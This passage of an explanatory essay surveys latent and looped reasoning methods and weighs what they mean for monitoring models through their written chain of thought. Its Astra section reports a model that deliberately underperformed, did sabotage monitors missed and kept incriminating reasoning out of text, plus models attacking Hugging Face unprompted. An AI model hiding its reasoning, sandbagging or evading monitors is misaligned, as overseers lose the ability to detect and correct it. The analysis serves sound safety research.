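Coconut gives up the tokens, so it needs another source of guidance. Hao and colleagues begin with ordinary training on written solutions and then remove the steps one at a time from the front, putting two vectors in place of each step for arithmetic. Applied to the multiplication from earlier, the recipe would look like this:

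| Stage | What follows the question | Text that training still checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 24 × 10 = 240, 24 × 7 = 168, 240 + 168 = 408, answer 408 |
| 1 | 2 vectors | 24 × 7 = 168, 240 + 168 = 408, answer 408 |
| 2 | 4 vectors | 240 + 168 = 408, answer 408 |
| 3 | 6 vectors | answer 408 |

At stage 1 the remaining text uses 240 without deriving it. To predict that number, the model has to work it out in the two vectors or somewhere else in its computation. The text therefore provides a training signal for the vectors. Hao and colleagues point out that the loss is lower when the vectors help with later steps, whether or not they resemble the sentence they replaced, so in principle the model could find a better representation than the written one.

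On GSM8K, Coconut scored 34.1%, about twice as much as GPT-2 without reasoning steps but less than the 42.9% GPT-2 reached with written steps. Part of the gain came from the training schedule, since GPT-2 reached 21.6% when trained through the same stages with no vectors, and 24.1% with meaningless "pause" tokens in their place. So ten of the 17.6 points that Coconut gained seem to depend on passing a vector forward.

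The training recipe is sensitive to small changes. Using three vectors per step instead of two made the loss rise sharply when a new stage began. Chen and colleagues' version reached 31.2% when they reset the optimiser (the part of the training algorithm that keeps a running average of past corrections) at each new stage, but only 24.7% when they did not. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that Coconut tends to lose what it learned in the early stages. Continuing to mix in examples from those stages, which contain more written steps, improved the latent steps and raised accuracy on GSM8K from 34.1% to 41.1%.

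Coconut helped the larger of two Llama models less. With one vector per step, it raised accuracy from 26.0% to 31.7% for Llama 3.2-3B and from 42.2% to 43.6% for Llama 3-8B, compared with answering immediately. Hao and colleagues suggest that extensive pretraining on language makes the change to latent reasoning harder for larger models. If so, the advantage of text would grow with model size. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and they were trained for only one epoch (one pass over the training data) in each later stage. A larger model can also do more of a grade-school problem without intermediate steps, which leaves less for latent steps to add.

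### What the other methods use as targets

Three later methods give the latent vectors more direct guidance. Cui and colleagues describe how each of them works:

| Method | Target for the latent steps | Where the target comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | the written steps that remain after the vectors | the text of the solution |
| CODI | at the end of the chain, the internal state of a teacher that has reasoned in writing | a model reading the solution |
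| SIM-CoT | the text of the matching step, which a decoder must recover from each vector | the text of the solution |
| CoLaR | the average of the vectors for every few consecutive tokens of the solution | embeddings of the solution |

CODI trains a latent model in a single stage, alongside a teacher model that writes out its reasoning. It pulls the latent model's state at a key token near the answer towards the teacher's state at the same point, which leaves the latent vectors before that token fairly unconstrained. SIM-CoT can be added to Coconut or CODI. CoLaR constrains the vectors most tightly.

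All four methods take their targets from written solutions, and more recent work often does the same. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (October 2026) trains its latent method on the same written solutions as its text baseline. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that earlier methods typically need such solutions, and tries to get a model to produce continuous steps by changing the training data from stage to stage. The other main option is to reward latent steps that lead to right answers.

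The training target for each latent vector matters a good deal. Chen and colleagues tested two targets with their staged recipe. Pulling each vector towards the average embedding of its written step, much as CoLaR does, cut accuracy from 31.2% to 23.2%. Requiring a decoder to recover the step from the vector, as in SIM-CoT, raised it to 34.9%, and to 39.1% with two vectors per step. An average is an easy target but loses information. Even a model given the true averages solved only 41.2% of the problems, less than GPT-2 managed when it wrote out every step. The decoder helped only when combined with the staged training, and a model with the same decoder but no stages stayed at 18.2%.

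These results qualify the third premise of the argument from pretraining. Nobody has a corpus of correct latent states, but developers can make substitutes from written solutions, which gives the latent chain part of the head start that written reasoning gets from pretraining. When Chen and colleagues replaced every token of the written solutions with its own latent state, accuracy approached but did not exceed that of written reasoning. They concluded that the quality of the text limits a method that imitates it. Such a method would also inherit the gaps in published solutions, such as the missing account of how someone thought of the trick in the windmill problem.

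Dilgren and Wiegreffe found direct signs of copying. On GSM8K, where their Coconut and CODI models did need some latent steps, they looked up which vocabulary tokens were closest to each latent vector. For 65% to 93% of the correctly solved problems, depending on the model, they could read off a complete standard solution in order. This should help people monitor such models, and it suggests that the models have mostly learned to do the written steps more briefly.

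### Whether trained models use their latent steps

A latent model can score well without using its latent steps. Cui and colleagues tested for this by removing the steps. On GSM8K, a CODI model built on Llama 3.2-1B solved around 30% of the problems without latent steps, compared with about 56% with them. On ProsQA, a harder relative of ProntoQA with two possible answers, removing the steps made almost no difference to the accuracy of Coconut, CODI or SIM-CoT. Only CoLaR's accuracy collapsed on both tasks, to nearly zero on GSM8K and roughly chance on ProsQA.

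In a second test they left the latent steps in place and added random noise about a hundred times as large as the vectors themselves. The results for the Llama models were:

| Method | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, noise | ProsQA, clean | ProsQA, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0% | 20.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CODI | 55.6% | 27.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
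| CoLaR | 25.2% | 3.3% | 98.2% | 60.9% |
| Written steps | 61.7% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 0.4% |

The pattern fits the idea that tighter targets leave less room for shortcuts. The comparison with written steps is imperfect, because guessing on ProsQA would give about 50%. A score of 0.4% therefore means that the noise stopped the model from producing any valid answer, which is a different failure from losing its reasoning. The latent models' high scores under noise are easier to interpret, since a model that gets 99.4% with its latent steps corrupted was not relying on them.

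Shortcuts also explain much of Coconut's original success on logic puzzles. Hao and colleagues reported 97.0% on ProsQA, against 77.5% for written reasoning. But their control, which used the same staged training with no latent steps, reached 95.5%, which suggested that the vectors were not the main cause. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this more carefully by training single models that could answer at once, in writing or with latent steps, so that all three modes had seen the same data. On both logic tasks, Coconut did no better than answering at once, and CODI came within 0.4 percentage points of it. On GSM8K, written reasoning stayed ahead.

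### Holding several possibilities at once

The most interesting claim for latent chains is that a vector might represent several candidate steps at once, letting the model pursue them all instead of committing to one word, as it must in text. Researchers call this superposition. Hao and colleagues believed they saw it in Coconut, which appeared to search a puzzle's possibilities in parallel.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, looked for superposition in three settings. The first uses Soft Thinking, a method that needs no training and feeds a model a weighted blend of token embeddings in place of a single token. In QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, the blends had almost the same effect as their most likely token. The internal vectors in the two cases had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. Because the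 blends were already weighted heavily toward one token, the researchers also fed a smaller model equal mixtures of random tokens. Its uncertainty still fell sharply in the last layers, but stayed high in a copy with random weights, so the model must have learned this collapse. Pretraining rewards a model for settling on the next token, which it does in the last layers.

Their second setting was GPT-2 with Coconut's fine-tuning, which scored 99.0% on ProsQA with latent steps and 96.6% without. The researchers tracked the probability each category in a puzzle received at each latent step, and the final answer had the highest probability from the start. The model had found the answer in one pass and then copied it through the later steps.

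Only small models trained from scratch on a simplified puzzle with a 40-symbol vocabulary showed signs of superposition. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with its latent steps and 13.8% without them. At intermediate steps, it spread its probability over the correct next category and the wrong neighbours.

Pretraining on language may not be the only thing that prevents superposition. In the same experiments, superposition survived when the researchers first trained a small model on written steps, and it faded in deeper models that had never seen ordinary language. An eight-layer model scored 80.7% with latent steps and 62.8% without them, while a twelve-layer model did about equally badly either way. GPT-2 also has twelve layers, so its shortcut may come as much from its size as from its pretraining. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues name both causes.

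Keeping possibilities open is also of limited use unless the model can choose well among them. Cui and colleagues had their improved Coconut take one latent step, then sampled 100 written completions for each problem. At least one completion was right for 82.3% of the problems, compared with 62.2% when the first step was in words. But the most common answer was right about 44% of the time in both cases. When the model took more latent steps before writing, its most common answer was right slightly less often than when those steps were written.

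### Where latent chains do better

The clearest practical benefit of latent reasoning is shorter output. On GSM8K, Hao and colleagues' GPT-2 generated about 8 tokens per problem with Coconut and 25 with written steps, and took 0.09 seconds instead of 0.26. On ProntoQA it needed 9 tokens instead of 92.5 and was slightly more accurate, though a model with no latent steps did equally well. CODI offers a better tradeoff between accuracy and length on arithmetic. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication on Llama 3.2-1B, it scored 56.0% with about 13 tokens, while written reasoning scored 59.4% with about 30. For a company that answers many easy questions, losing about three points to halve the output could be worthwhile. In *Latent Thought Flow*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that their reward-trained latent method even beats written reasoning.

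Mathematical results also give reason to expect more from latent reasoning. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, describe a problem as a graph of small operations, each using the results of earlier ones. The graph's size is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations. They prove that a model reasoning in writing can evaluate the graph in a number of steps proportional to the graph's size, while a latent chain or looped model can do so in a number proportional to its depth.

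A model that reasons in writing could add up 1,024 numbers by writing out 1,023 additions one after another. Adding the numbers in pairs, starting with 512 additions at once, takes only ten rounds. A large enough latent vector can hold all the results of a round, so ten latent steps are enough. More generally, Xu and Sato show that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, latent reasoning can solve problems that written reasoning cannot when the number of steps is limited to a fixed power of log n, where n is the length of the input.

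Written reasoning has its own advantage, which is that the model samples each token from its probabilities and later steps can build on the result. This lets the model run randomised algorithms, for example to estimate the number of ways to colour a map by sampling colourings. Some counting problems probably have no efficient exact method but do have good random estimates. Xu and Sato prove that written reasoning can produce such estimates in cases where a latent chain without randomness cannot. A latent method could close this gap by adding randomness to its vectors, as Zou and colleagues do.

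Both proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training can find them. The proof for latent steps also allows the model to grow with the number of operations, so the model that adds 1,024 numbers in ten steps has to be wide enough for hundreds of additions at once. In the experiments on GPT-2, a network with six extra latent steps could compute more than one without them, but outcome supervision failed to find weights that used this extra capacity.

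### Larger models and longer chains

Most of the evidence against latent chains comes from models with about a billion weights or fewer, tested on grade-school arithmetic and artificial logic puzzles. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) criticizes earlier studies on the same grounds and extends its own analysis to 8 billion weights, which is still far smaller than frontier models. Nearly all of these experiments fine-tune a model that first learned to work with tokens. Shibo Hao told Quanta Magazine that Coconut would probably have done better at arithmetic if it had learned latent reasoning from the start. If that is right, the results reflect the difficulty of switching from tokens more than the value of latent reasoning.

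The latent-feedback designs of 2026 test this, because some of them introduce the vector during pretraining. The *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) fuses the last hidden vector with the next token's embedding. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets every layer read the deeper layers of the previous position, and switches this on for the last quarter of pretraining. In a model with 4 billion weights, average accuracy on seventeen benchmarks rose from 45.1% to 47.0%. In a smaller model, loss fell as much as it would have with 1.38 times as much training text. These gains are modest, but the second passes of training take a manageable amount of compute, and running the model takes only about 1% more.

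Adding feedback to a finished model can also work. Cai and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B a second stream of vectors that runs from each token to the next. The stream starts with no influence, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. After training on 5 billion tokens, it beat a standard model with the same training by 7 points on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition, and by 13 points on the 2025 exam. Its solutions were 9% to 16% shorter. With equal computation, it still did better on competition problems but not on a broader set of tests.

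Coconut may have struggled partly because it feeds back the vector from the last layer, which pretraining has pushed towards a single token. When Cai and colleagues had their model learn which layers should contribute to the stream, the middle layers contributed most and the top third almost nothing. Xiong and colleagues also found that the final layer was not the best source. Some of the conflict between language pretraining and latent reasoning may therefore come from taking the vector from the wrong layer, which engineers can fix.

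The strongest evidence for long latent chains comes from an experiment by Cai and colleagues, who trained a model on written solutions with between 25% and 90% of the reasoning replaced by meaningless filler tokens. At test time the model received a problem and some fillers and had to answer immediately. On GSM8K it scored 21% with no fillers and 40% with 1,024. A standard model with the same training gained nothing from the fillers. Neither did the new model when the researchers set its carried vector to zero, so it was evidently using the vector for computation that never appeared as text. Sixteen fillers or fewer brought no benefit, and most of the gain came between 64 and 1,024, far more than the number of latent steps in Coconut and its successors. A thousand positions through 32 layers also allow more than 30,000 layers of computation that isn't written as text, well past Arike's threshold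 for neuralese, although the model may not use all of it.

The result comes from a single training run, and 40% is a low score for this model. After ordinary training on written reasoning, standard Qwen3.5-4B solves more than 90% of the same problems when it can write out its steps. The model learned even its hidden reasoning from written solutions, because the words that fillers had not replaced served as training targets and taught it what to carry forward.

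## Looped models, which learn extra internal computation from the same text

Cai and colleagues' model learned its hidden reasoning from written solutions. A looped model, which runs some of its layers more than once before producing each token, can learn hidden reasoning from any text, because training on each token updates the repeated layers along with the others. The human writing that gives written reasoning its advantage therefore also trains this form of latent reasoning. This is the most serious objection to the argument from pretraining.

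### One prediction, forwards and backwards

Suppose a looped model has read "24 × 17 = 240 +" and has to predict 168. The model has opening layers, a block of middle layers, F, that it runs four times, and closing layers.

1. The opening layers turn each token into a vector. Call the vector at the last position e.
2. The block combines e with a starting state h₀ to give h₁, then combines e with h₁ to give h₂, and so on up to h₄. In symbols, hₖ = F(hₖ₋₁, e). On every pass, attention also draws on the states at earlier positions.
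3. The closing layers turn h₄ into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the loss is −log p(168).

Training then works backwards. Let gₖ be the gradient of the loss at hₖ. The closing layers give g₄, and each earlier gradient follows from the one after it: gₖ₋₁ = gₖ · ∂hₖ/∂hₖ₋₁. The same weights θ did the work on all four passes, so their correction has four parts:

∂L/∂θ = g₁ · ∂h₁/∂θ + g₂ · ∂h₂/∂θ + g₃ · ∂h₃/∂θ + g₄ · ∂h₄/∂θ

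(Each ∂hₖ/∂θ is taken with the incoming state held fixed.) A single bad prediction of 168 changes what the block does on every pass, and training requires no target values for h₁, h₂ and h₃.

A latent chain trained only on answers also has intermediate states without targets, and it learned almost nothing in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Training checks a chain of 100 latent vectors against a target only once, at the end. It checks a looped model with four passes per token after every fourth pass, so a text of 1,000 tokens provides about a thousand checks.

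Looped models can also be trained on all positions in parallel. The state at one position on pass 3 depends on states from pass 2 and, layer by layer, on earlier positions in the same pass, but never on the finished output of an earlier position. The hardware can therefore run pass 1 for the whole text at once, then pass 2, and so on. A text of 4,096 tokens takes four sequential passes through the block, while a latent chain of that length would take 4,096.

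Sending the gradient back through every pass uses a lot of memory, because the computer has to store each pass's intermediate results. According to *Truncate or Not?* (2026), developers of looped language models usually send the gradient back through only the last few passes, or the last half. This saves memory and computation but biases the weight updates. The early passes still improve, because all passes share the same weights.

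### What looped models have achieved

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes Huginn, a model built to try this at a realistic scale. Huginn has 3.5 billion weights and learned from 800 billion tokens. It stores only eight layers but runs the middle four 32 times on average during training, so a typical prediction goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The researchers varied the number of passes at random, and the finished model could use up to 64. Its scores on reasoning benchmarks rose with the number of passes.

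That rise could mean that Huginn carries out successive steps of a solution, or only that it refines its first answer. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for these steps inside the model and found limited evidence of them.

Saunshi and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), compared looped models, which run k layers L times, with ordinary models of the same depth, which have k × L different layers. The looped models predicted text less well, as measured by perplexity, but came close to the ordinary models on reasoning tasks and sometimes beat them. A plausible explanation is that looped models have fewer weights for memorising facts but keep the depth needed to work through a problem. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of depth, so each doubling of the number of passes, which also doubled the computation, improved accuracy by about the same amount. The researchers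 also tried encouraging the weights of different passes to be similar rather than identical, to recover some of the loss in text prediction.

Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained the Ouro models on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn, with four passes through the models' layers. The two models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion weights on many benchmarks. But running 2.6 billion weights four times takes about as much computation as running 10 billion once, so the looped models have a smaller advantage in computation than in size. Zhu and colleagues also found that Ouro could store no more knowledge than an ordinary model of its size, and that its advantage came from using that knowledge better. So a looped model seems to learn methods from the corpus more readily than facts.

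Companies and researchers have since built looped models with much larger training sets. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from 2026, learned from 28 trillion tokens and runs its 22 layers twice. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, reports that its developers found two passes the best compromise, because more passes barely improved the model and made training much slower and more expensive. HRM-Text, which has a billion weights, was trained on just 40 billion tokens for about $1,500. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) notes that it competes with open models of 2 to 7 billion weights on reasoning benchmarks. Some of its training tokens were synthetic, though, so the data may partly explain this result.

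The number of passes has fallen as training has grown, as Arike notes in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026), using a literature survey that an AI model wrote for the piece. Huginn averaged 32 passes, Ouro used four, and Loopie, from July 2026, uses two. Loopie is the largest looped model in the survey, with 20 billion weights, about 2 billion of them active for each token. If looping helped more at larger scale, we would expect the number of passes to have risen.

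### Turning an ordinary model into a looped one

A developer can build a looped model from one that is already trained. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) takes a trained 16-layer model and divides it into seven opening layers, four that repeat and five closing layers. The researchers then continue ordinary next-token training on Dolmino, a mixture of text made for the later part of pretraining. They pick one number of passes at random for each training step, so the repeated layers are trained at different depths. They train versions that average 4, 8 and 32 passes. With r passes, a token goes through 7 + 4r + 5 layers, or 28, 44 and 140 layers at those averages.

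Training a converted looped model doesn't require written solutions as targets, unlike Coconut's staged training. The converted model still begins and ends each prediction with the layers that learned from text. Looping adds computation only between those layers, and the model still produces a token with every prediction.

### What four passes cost

The example model has 24 layers of 50 million weights each, not counting the parts that turn tokens into vectors and back. The table compares running it four times with two other ways of using four times the computation.

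| Design | Stored weights | Layers each token goes through | Computation per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, once | 1.2 billion | 24 | 1× |
| 24 layers, four times | 1.2 billion | 96 | 4× |
| 96 different layers | 4.8 billion | 96 | 4× |
| 24 layers, each twice as wide | 4.8 billion | 24 | 4× |

At two bytes per weight, the looped model needs 2.4 gigabytes of memory for its weights and the larger models need 9.6. The looped model takes about as long as the 96-layer model to produce a token, and longer than the wide model, which does more of its computation in parallel. A developer could also keep the original model and train it on four times as much text for the same price.

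The 96-layer model can do anything the looped model can, since training could in principle make its four groups of 24 layers identical. Looping can therefore help only by saving memory or by making good solutions easier to find in training. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), the paper on Loopie, accepts that a looped model should beat an ordinary one given the same computation, not just one with the same number of stored weights. Its recipe is to choose the width, the number of stored layers and the number of passes together for a fixed training budget.

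Results on that stricter test are mixed. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* cites a 2026 comparison in which more looping was strictly worse at equal depth, once researchers had chosen the best model size and amount of data for each design. Arike's post on Astra includes a more favourable estimate from another paper on recurrent depth, in which running a block twice was worth about 1.38 times as many weights. A looped model of 7.25 billion weights would then perform like an ordinary one of 10 billion. That is a useful saving in memory, but running every layer twice would take as much computation as an ordinary model of 14.5 billion weights.

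Looping also makes a model harder to keep stable. Each layer adds something to the vector that passes through it. In an untrained ordinary model, these additions point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, so four times as many layers make their sum about twice as long. A looped model adds much the same thing on every pass, so four passes make the sum about four times as long. *Loop-μP* (2026) measured this on a 12-layer stack at the start of training. To keep the vectors at a steady size with N passes, a developer has to scale each layer's addition by 1/N, whereas 1/√N is enough for an ordinary model N times as deep.

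Corrections also build up. When four passes all produce the same correction, the shared weights receive it four times, and all four passes apply the enlarged change on the next prediction. With plain gradient descent, the effect can be sixteen times that of correcting a single layer, compared with four times for four separate layers. An existing method for deep transformers multiplies the vector entering each layer by (2N)^¼, where N is the number of layers the token goes through, counting repeats. This reduces the relative effect of what the layer adds. For looped models, *DeepLoop* (2026) derives a multiplier of (2N)^½ instead. With 12 layers run four times, N is 48 and the multiplier rises from about 3.1 to 9.8. In tests on models the size of GPT-2, the new rule lowered the loss at every number of passes above one. Researchers seem to be solving ordinary engineering problems like this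 one, but the evidence comes from small models.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

Until September 2026 the debate concerned research models and small open models. On 1 September *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", and Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, responded with an expletive.

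Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move "potentially reckless". He pointed out that after several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July without being told to, investigators worked out what had happened largely by reading the models' written reasoning.

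Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the computation in the company's frontier models, Astra included, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who are listed first on the 2025 paper on monitorability, made similar statements about depth. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring written reasoning, but that such monitoring was fragile and getting worse for reasons that did not depend on architecture. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence, and OpenAI gave Hashim no further detail.

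The statement rules out a model that runs through thousands of layers between words, at least as OpenAI runs it. Arike guesses from the figure that Astra makes three or four passes, assuming that a single pass is somewhat shallower than GPT-4. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, and the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, a safety group, therefore think Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

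Greenblatt replied that even if the depth is low today, OpenAI might have a "dial" it could turn up later. A deeper ordinary model takes more compute throughout its training, whereas a looped model can do most of its training with few passes and perhaps switch to more with little or no extra training, as Huginn did when it went from 32 passes to 64. Greenblatt asked whether Astra could run usefully at greater depth, whether its ability to reason within a single forward pass was above the trend, and whether the design made it natural to add far more passes in the next model. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were also less worried about Astra than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further. The number of passes in the open literature has been falling, which is evidence against that fear, but nobody outside the companies knows how looping behaves at frontier scale.

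Raschka thought the alarm was misplaced, arguing that repeating layers is a small change that roughly doubles a model's effective size without doubling the memory it needs, and that it does not by itself suppress written reasoning. The repeated layers run before the model produces the next token, as all layers do. Raschka grants that a model with more passes may need to write fewer steps, but notes that a bigger model may too. That comparison is fair for two passes. It is less reassuring for a design whose depth can grow tenfold without more stored weights, because nobody enlarges an ordinary transformer that way.

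Repeating layers adds computation, but it saves memory or written steps that the model no longer needs. Press accounts also got this wrong. Kahn describes looping as a way to use less computing power for each prompt.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The model's safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage that OpenAI's monitors missed. OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and infers that evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The card's section on training mentions reinforcement learning and a "long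 internal chain of thought", but not the model's architecture.

Accounts differ on whether looping caused the decline. Gizmodo reports that Korbak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, attributed it to more capable models rather than to changes in architecture. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear and the public evidence consistent with a large contribution from greater depth. According to the card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability was significantly lower "across most output token lengths". A monitor therefore catches less even when Astra writes as much as Sol did, so shorter reasoning cannot fully explain the decline. Either greater control over what it writes or an ability to do the incriminating reasoning without writing it down would produce this pattern. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations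 by testing Astra with different numbers of passes, if its design allows this, but has published no such comparison.

Astra still writes out its reasoning, which is what matters for the argument from pretraining. If the report is right, OpenAI has added a limited amount of hidden computation to a model that reasons in text, at a scale where no latent chain of thought has yet competed with written reasoning.

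### How much looping would count as leaving text

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, defined "text bottlenecks" in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*. An AI has them if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations in the generation of an answer passes through a format made up mostly of words or pieces of words. Some people must be able to understand the words, but the words need not be an honest account of the computation. Only heavy operations count, and Roger estimates that a forward pass of GPT-3 has about 400 of them, so a model of that depth could run 250 passes without producing a word and still qualify. Arike's stricter limit of 10,000 operations allows 25 passes.

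Existing looped models are far from either limit. With 64 passes, Huginn goes through 260 layers, or about 1,040 operations at Roger's rate of four per layer. To exceed 100,000 operations, it would need more than 6,000 passes per token. If GPT-4 was about as deep as GPT-3, Pachocki's statement puts Astra at no more than about 800.

Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thinks limits of this size mean very little. Irving has asked specialists in circuit complexity, the field that studies what networks of simple operations can compute, and they have so far agreed that a cap on depth restricts computation much only if the cap is very low. Irving calls a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". This is a good objection to treating 100,000 operations as a safe amount. But ordinary transformers already have about a hundred layers, so if Irving is right, they can also do more hidden computation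 than the usual argument for monitoring assumes, and looping makes an existing problem worse. Arike thinks twice GPT-4's depth is too little for a model to plan a robust way of faking the records of its own actions, but ten or twenty times might be enough.

Opaque serial depth, the measure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced, avoids a single threshold and gives a number that people can compare across models. Sheffield and colleagues offer an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

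depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here d is the length of the hidden vectors, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Looping a model's whole stack multiplies its depth by the number of passes. With vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer adds 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| 60 layers, once | 5,160 |
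| 120 layers, once | 10,320 |
| 60 layers, twice | 10,320 |
| 60 layers, four times | 20,640 |
| 60 layers, with 1,000 latent vectors in a row | 5,160,000 |

No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, according to Sheffield and colleagues. Four passes would take this imaginary model beyond that, but a long latent chain would be hundreds of times deeper still. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active weights, so doubling it by ordinary scaling takes about sixteen times as many weights. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that this would take three to four years at the current pace, whereas looping can double depth in one new model.

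Depth figures depend on how operations are counted. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound, because they let each elementary operation do more. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated the same way. A repetitive calculation that takes little compute can also inflate the figure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, gets about 12,200 of its depth from a routine that repeatedly rescales sixteen numbers and has no learned weights, so the model can hardly be doing any hidden reasoning there.

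The number of passes per token may also understate the length of the hidden computation. A looped model stores vectors from each pass for use at later positions, and a developer can save memory by keeping fewer of them. If the first pass at one token can use what the last pass at an earlier token produced, information gets from the end of the loop back to its beginning without becoming a word, and the hidden path lengthens with every token. Geiping and colleagues noticed that sharing stored vectors between passes made the computation in Huginn deeper than the number of passes. Pachocki didn't say in the statement how Astra stores its vectors, or whether the factor of two applies to one token or to a whole answer.

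Roger also set up a prediction market, *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, on whether the first AI to speed up AI progress thirtyfold will meet the definition. It stood at 47% in December 2025, the same value Arike had quoted earlier that year, well before the news about Astra. The market was tiny, so the number deserves little weight. It is also almost no evidence about modest looping, because a model that makes two or four passes and writes out its reasoning would count as using text.

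### Which premises survive

Looped models are not evidence against the first two premises of the argument from pretraining, because they depend on the steps in human text, and on the training targets those steps provide, as much as any other model does.

The third premise, that no corpus of correct latent states exists, is still true but matters much less, because looping places the latent steps between one written target and the next, where ordinary text can train them. The fourth premise concerns the resources that conversion requires, and looping changes which resources a developer needs. The model doesn't have to learn a new format, and the developer doesn't have to collect a separate body of solutions, but every extra pass uses computation that could have gone into a larger model or more text.

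When an author writes out the working for 24 × 17, the loops need only carry out one small step at a time, but when the author gives just the answer, the same four passes have to do the whole multiplication. A looped model therefore learns to do several steps internally from text that skips them. A few passes may be enough when the text skips only a little. When it leaves out as much thinking as the windmill solution does, the model faces the same problem as a latent chain trained on answers alone, and has only a few passes to solve it.

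The model also still learns from the corpus to write its steps down, and nothing in next-token training rewards it for leaving them out. After pretraining, a looped model can therefore do more computation before each word, and it has the same head start in written reasoning as an ordinary transformer. The argument from pretraining is still a reason to expect the long chain of reasoning to stay in text, but it is hardly any reason to expect the computation between words to stay as shallow as it is now.

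## How better pretraining also improves answers given without written steps

When authors skip steps, an ordinary transformer learns to work them out internally, as a looped model does. Pretraining on human writing therefore also trains it to reason within a single forward pass, without writing the steps down.

### A step that nobody wrote down

Suppose a story contains the sentences "Anna caught the 9:40 train, which takes 35 minutes. The meeting was at 10:30, so she had 15 minutes to spare." To predict "15", a model has to work out that the train arrives at 10:15 and subtract that from 10:30. The text never mentions 10:15, so the model must do both calculations in the one forward pass that predicts "15".

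A model that can't do this might still have learned that writers usually give such gaps in multiples of five minutes. If it spread its probability evenly over the twelve multiples up to an hour, its loss on "15" would be −ln(1/12), or about 2.48. A model that calculates the answer and gives it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Training therefore favours weights that do the hidden calculation. If the author had added "The train got in at 10:15", the same story would have trained the model to write the step down.

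Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If one token in a thousand required a calculation like the one for Anna's 15 minutes, learning to do these calculations would lower the average loss by about 0.0024 and the perplexity by about 0.24%. A large gain in hidden reasoning can therefore have little effect on perplexity, and most of a fall in perplexity may come from tokens that need no reasoning, such as names and common phrases.

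### What OpenAI found in its own models

In November 2026 OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), a study of how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect the monitoring of written reasoning. The study used two indirect measures. The first, no-CoT capability, is what a model can solve without a written chain of thought. A model that scores high on this measure can do more thinking that a monitor never sees. The second, CoT controllability, is how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, and a high score means it may be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of the text.

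Pachocki and colleagues found that lower base-model perplexity and some architecture changes improve reasoning without written steps (no-CoT reasoning). Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. The researchers call their measures of no-CoT reasoning and controllability imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. The conclusion is awkward for OpenAI, which calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, its arguments that its models are safe enough to train and use. OpenAI can also compare its unreleased base models before and after later training, which outsiders cannot do.

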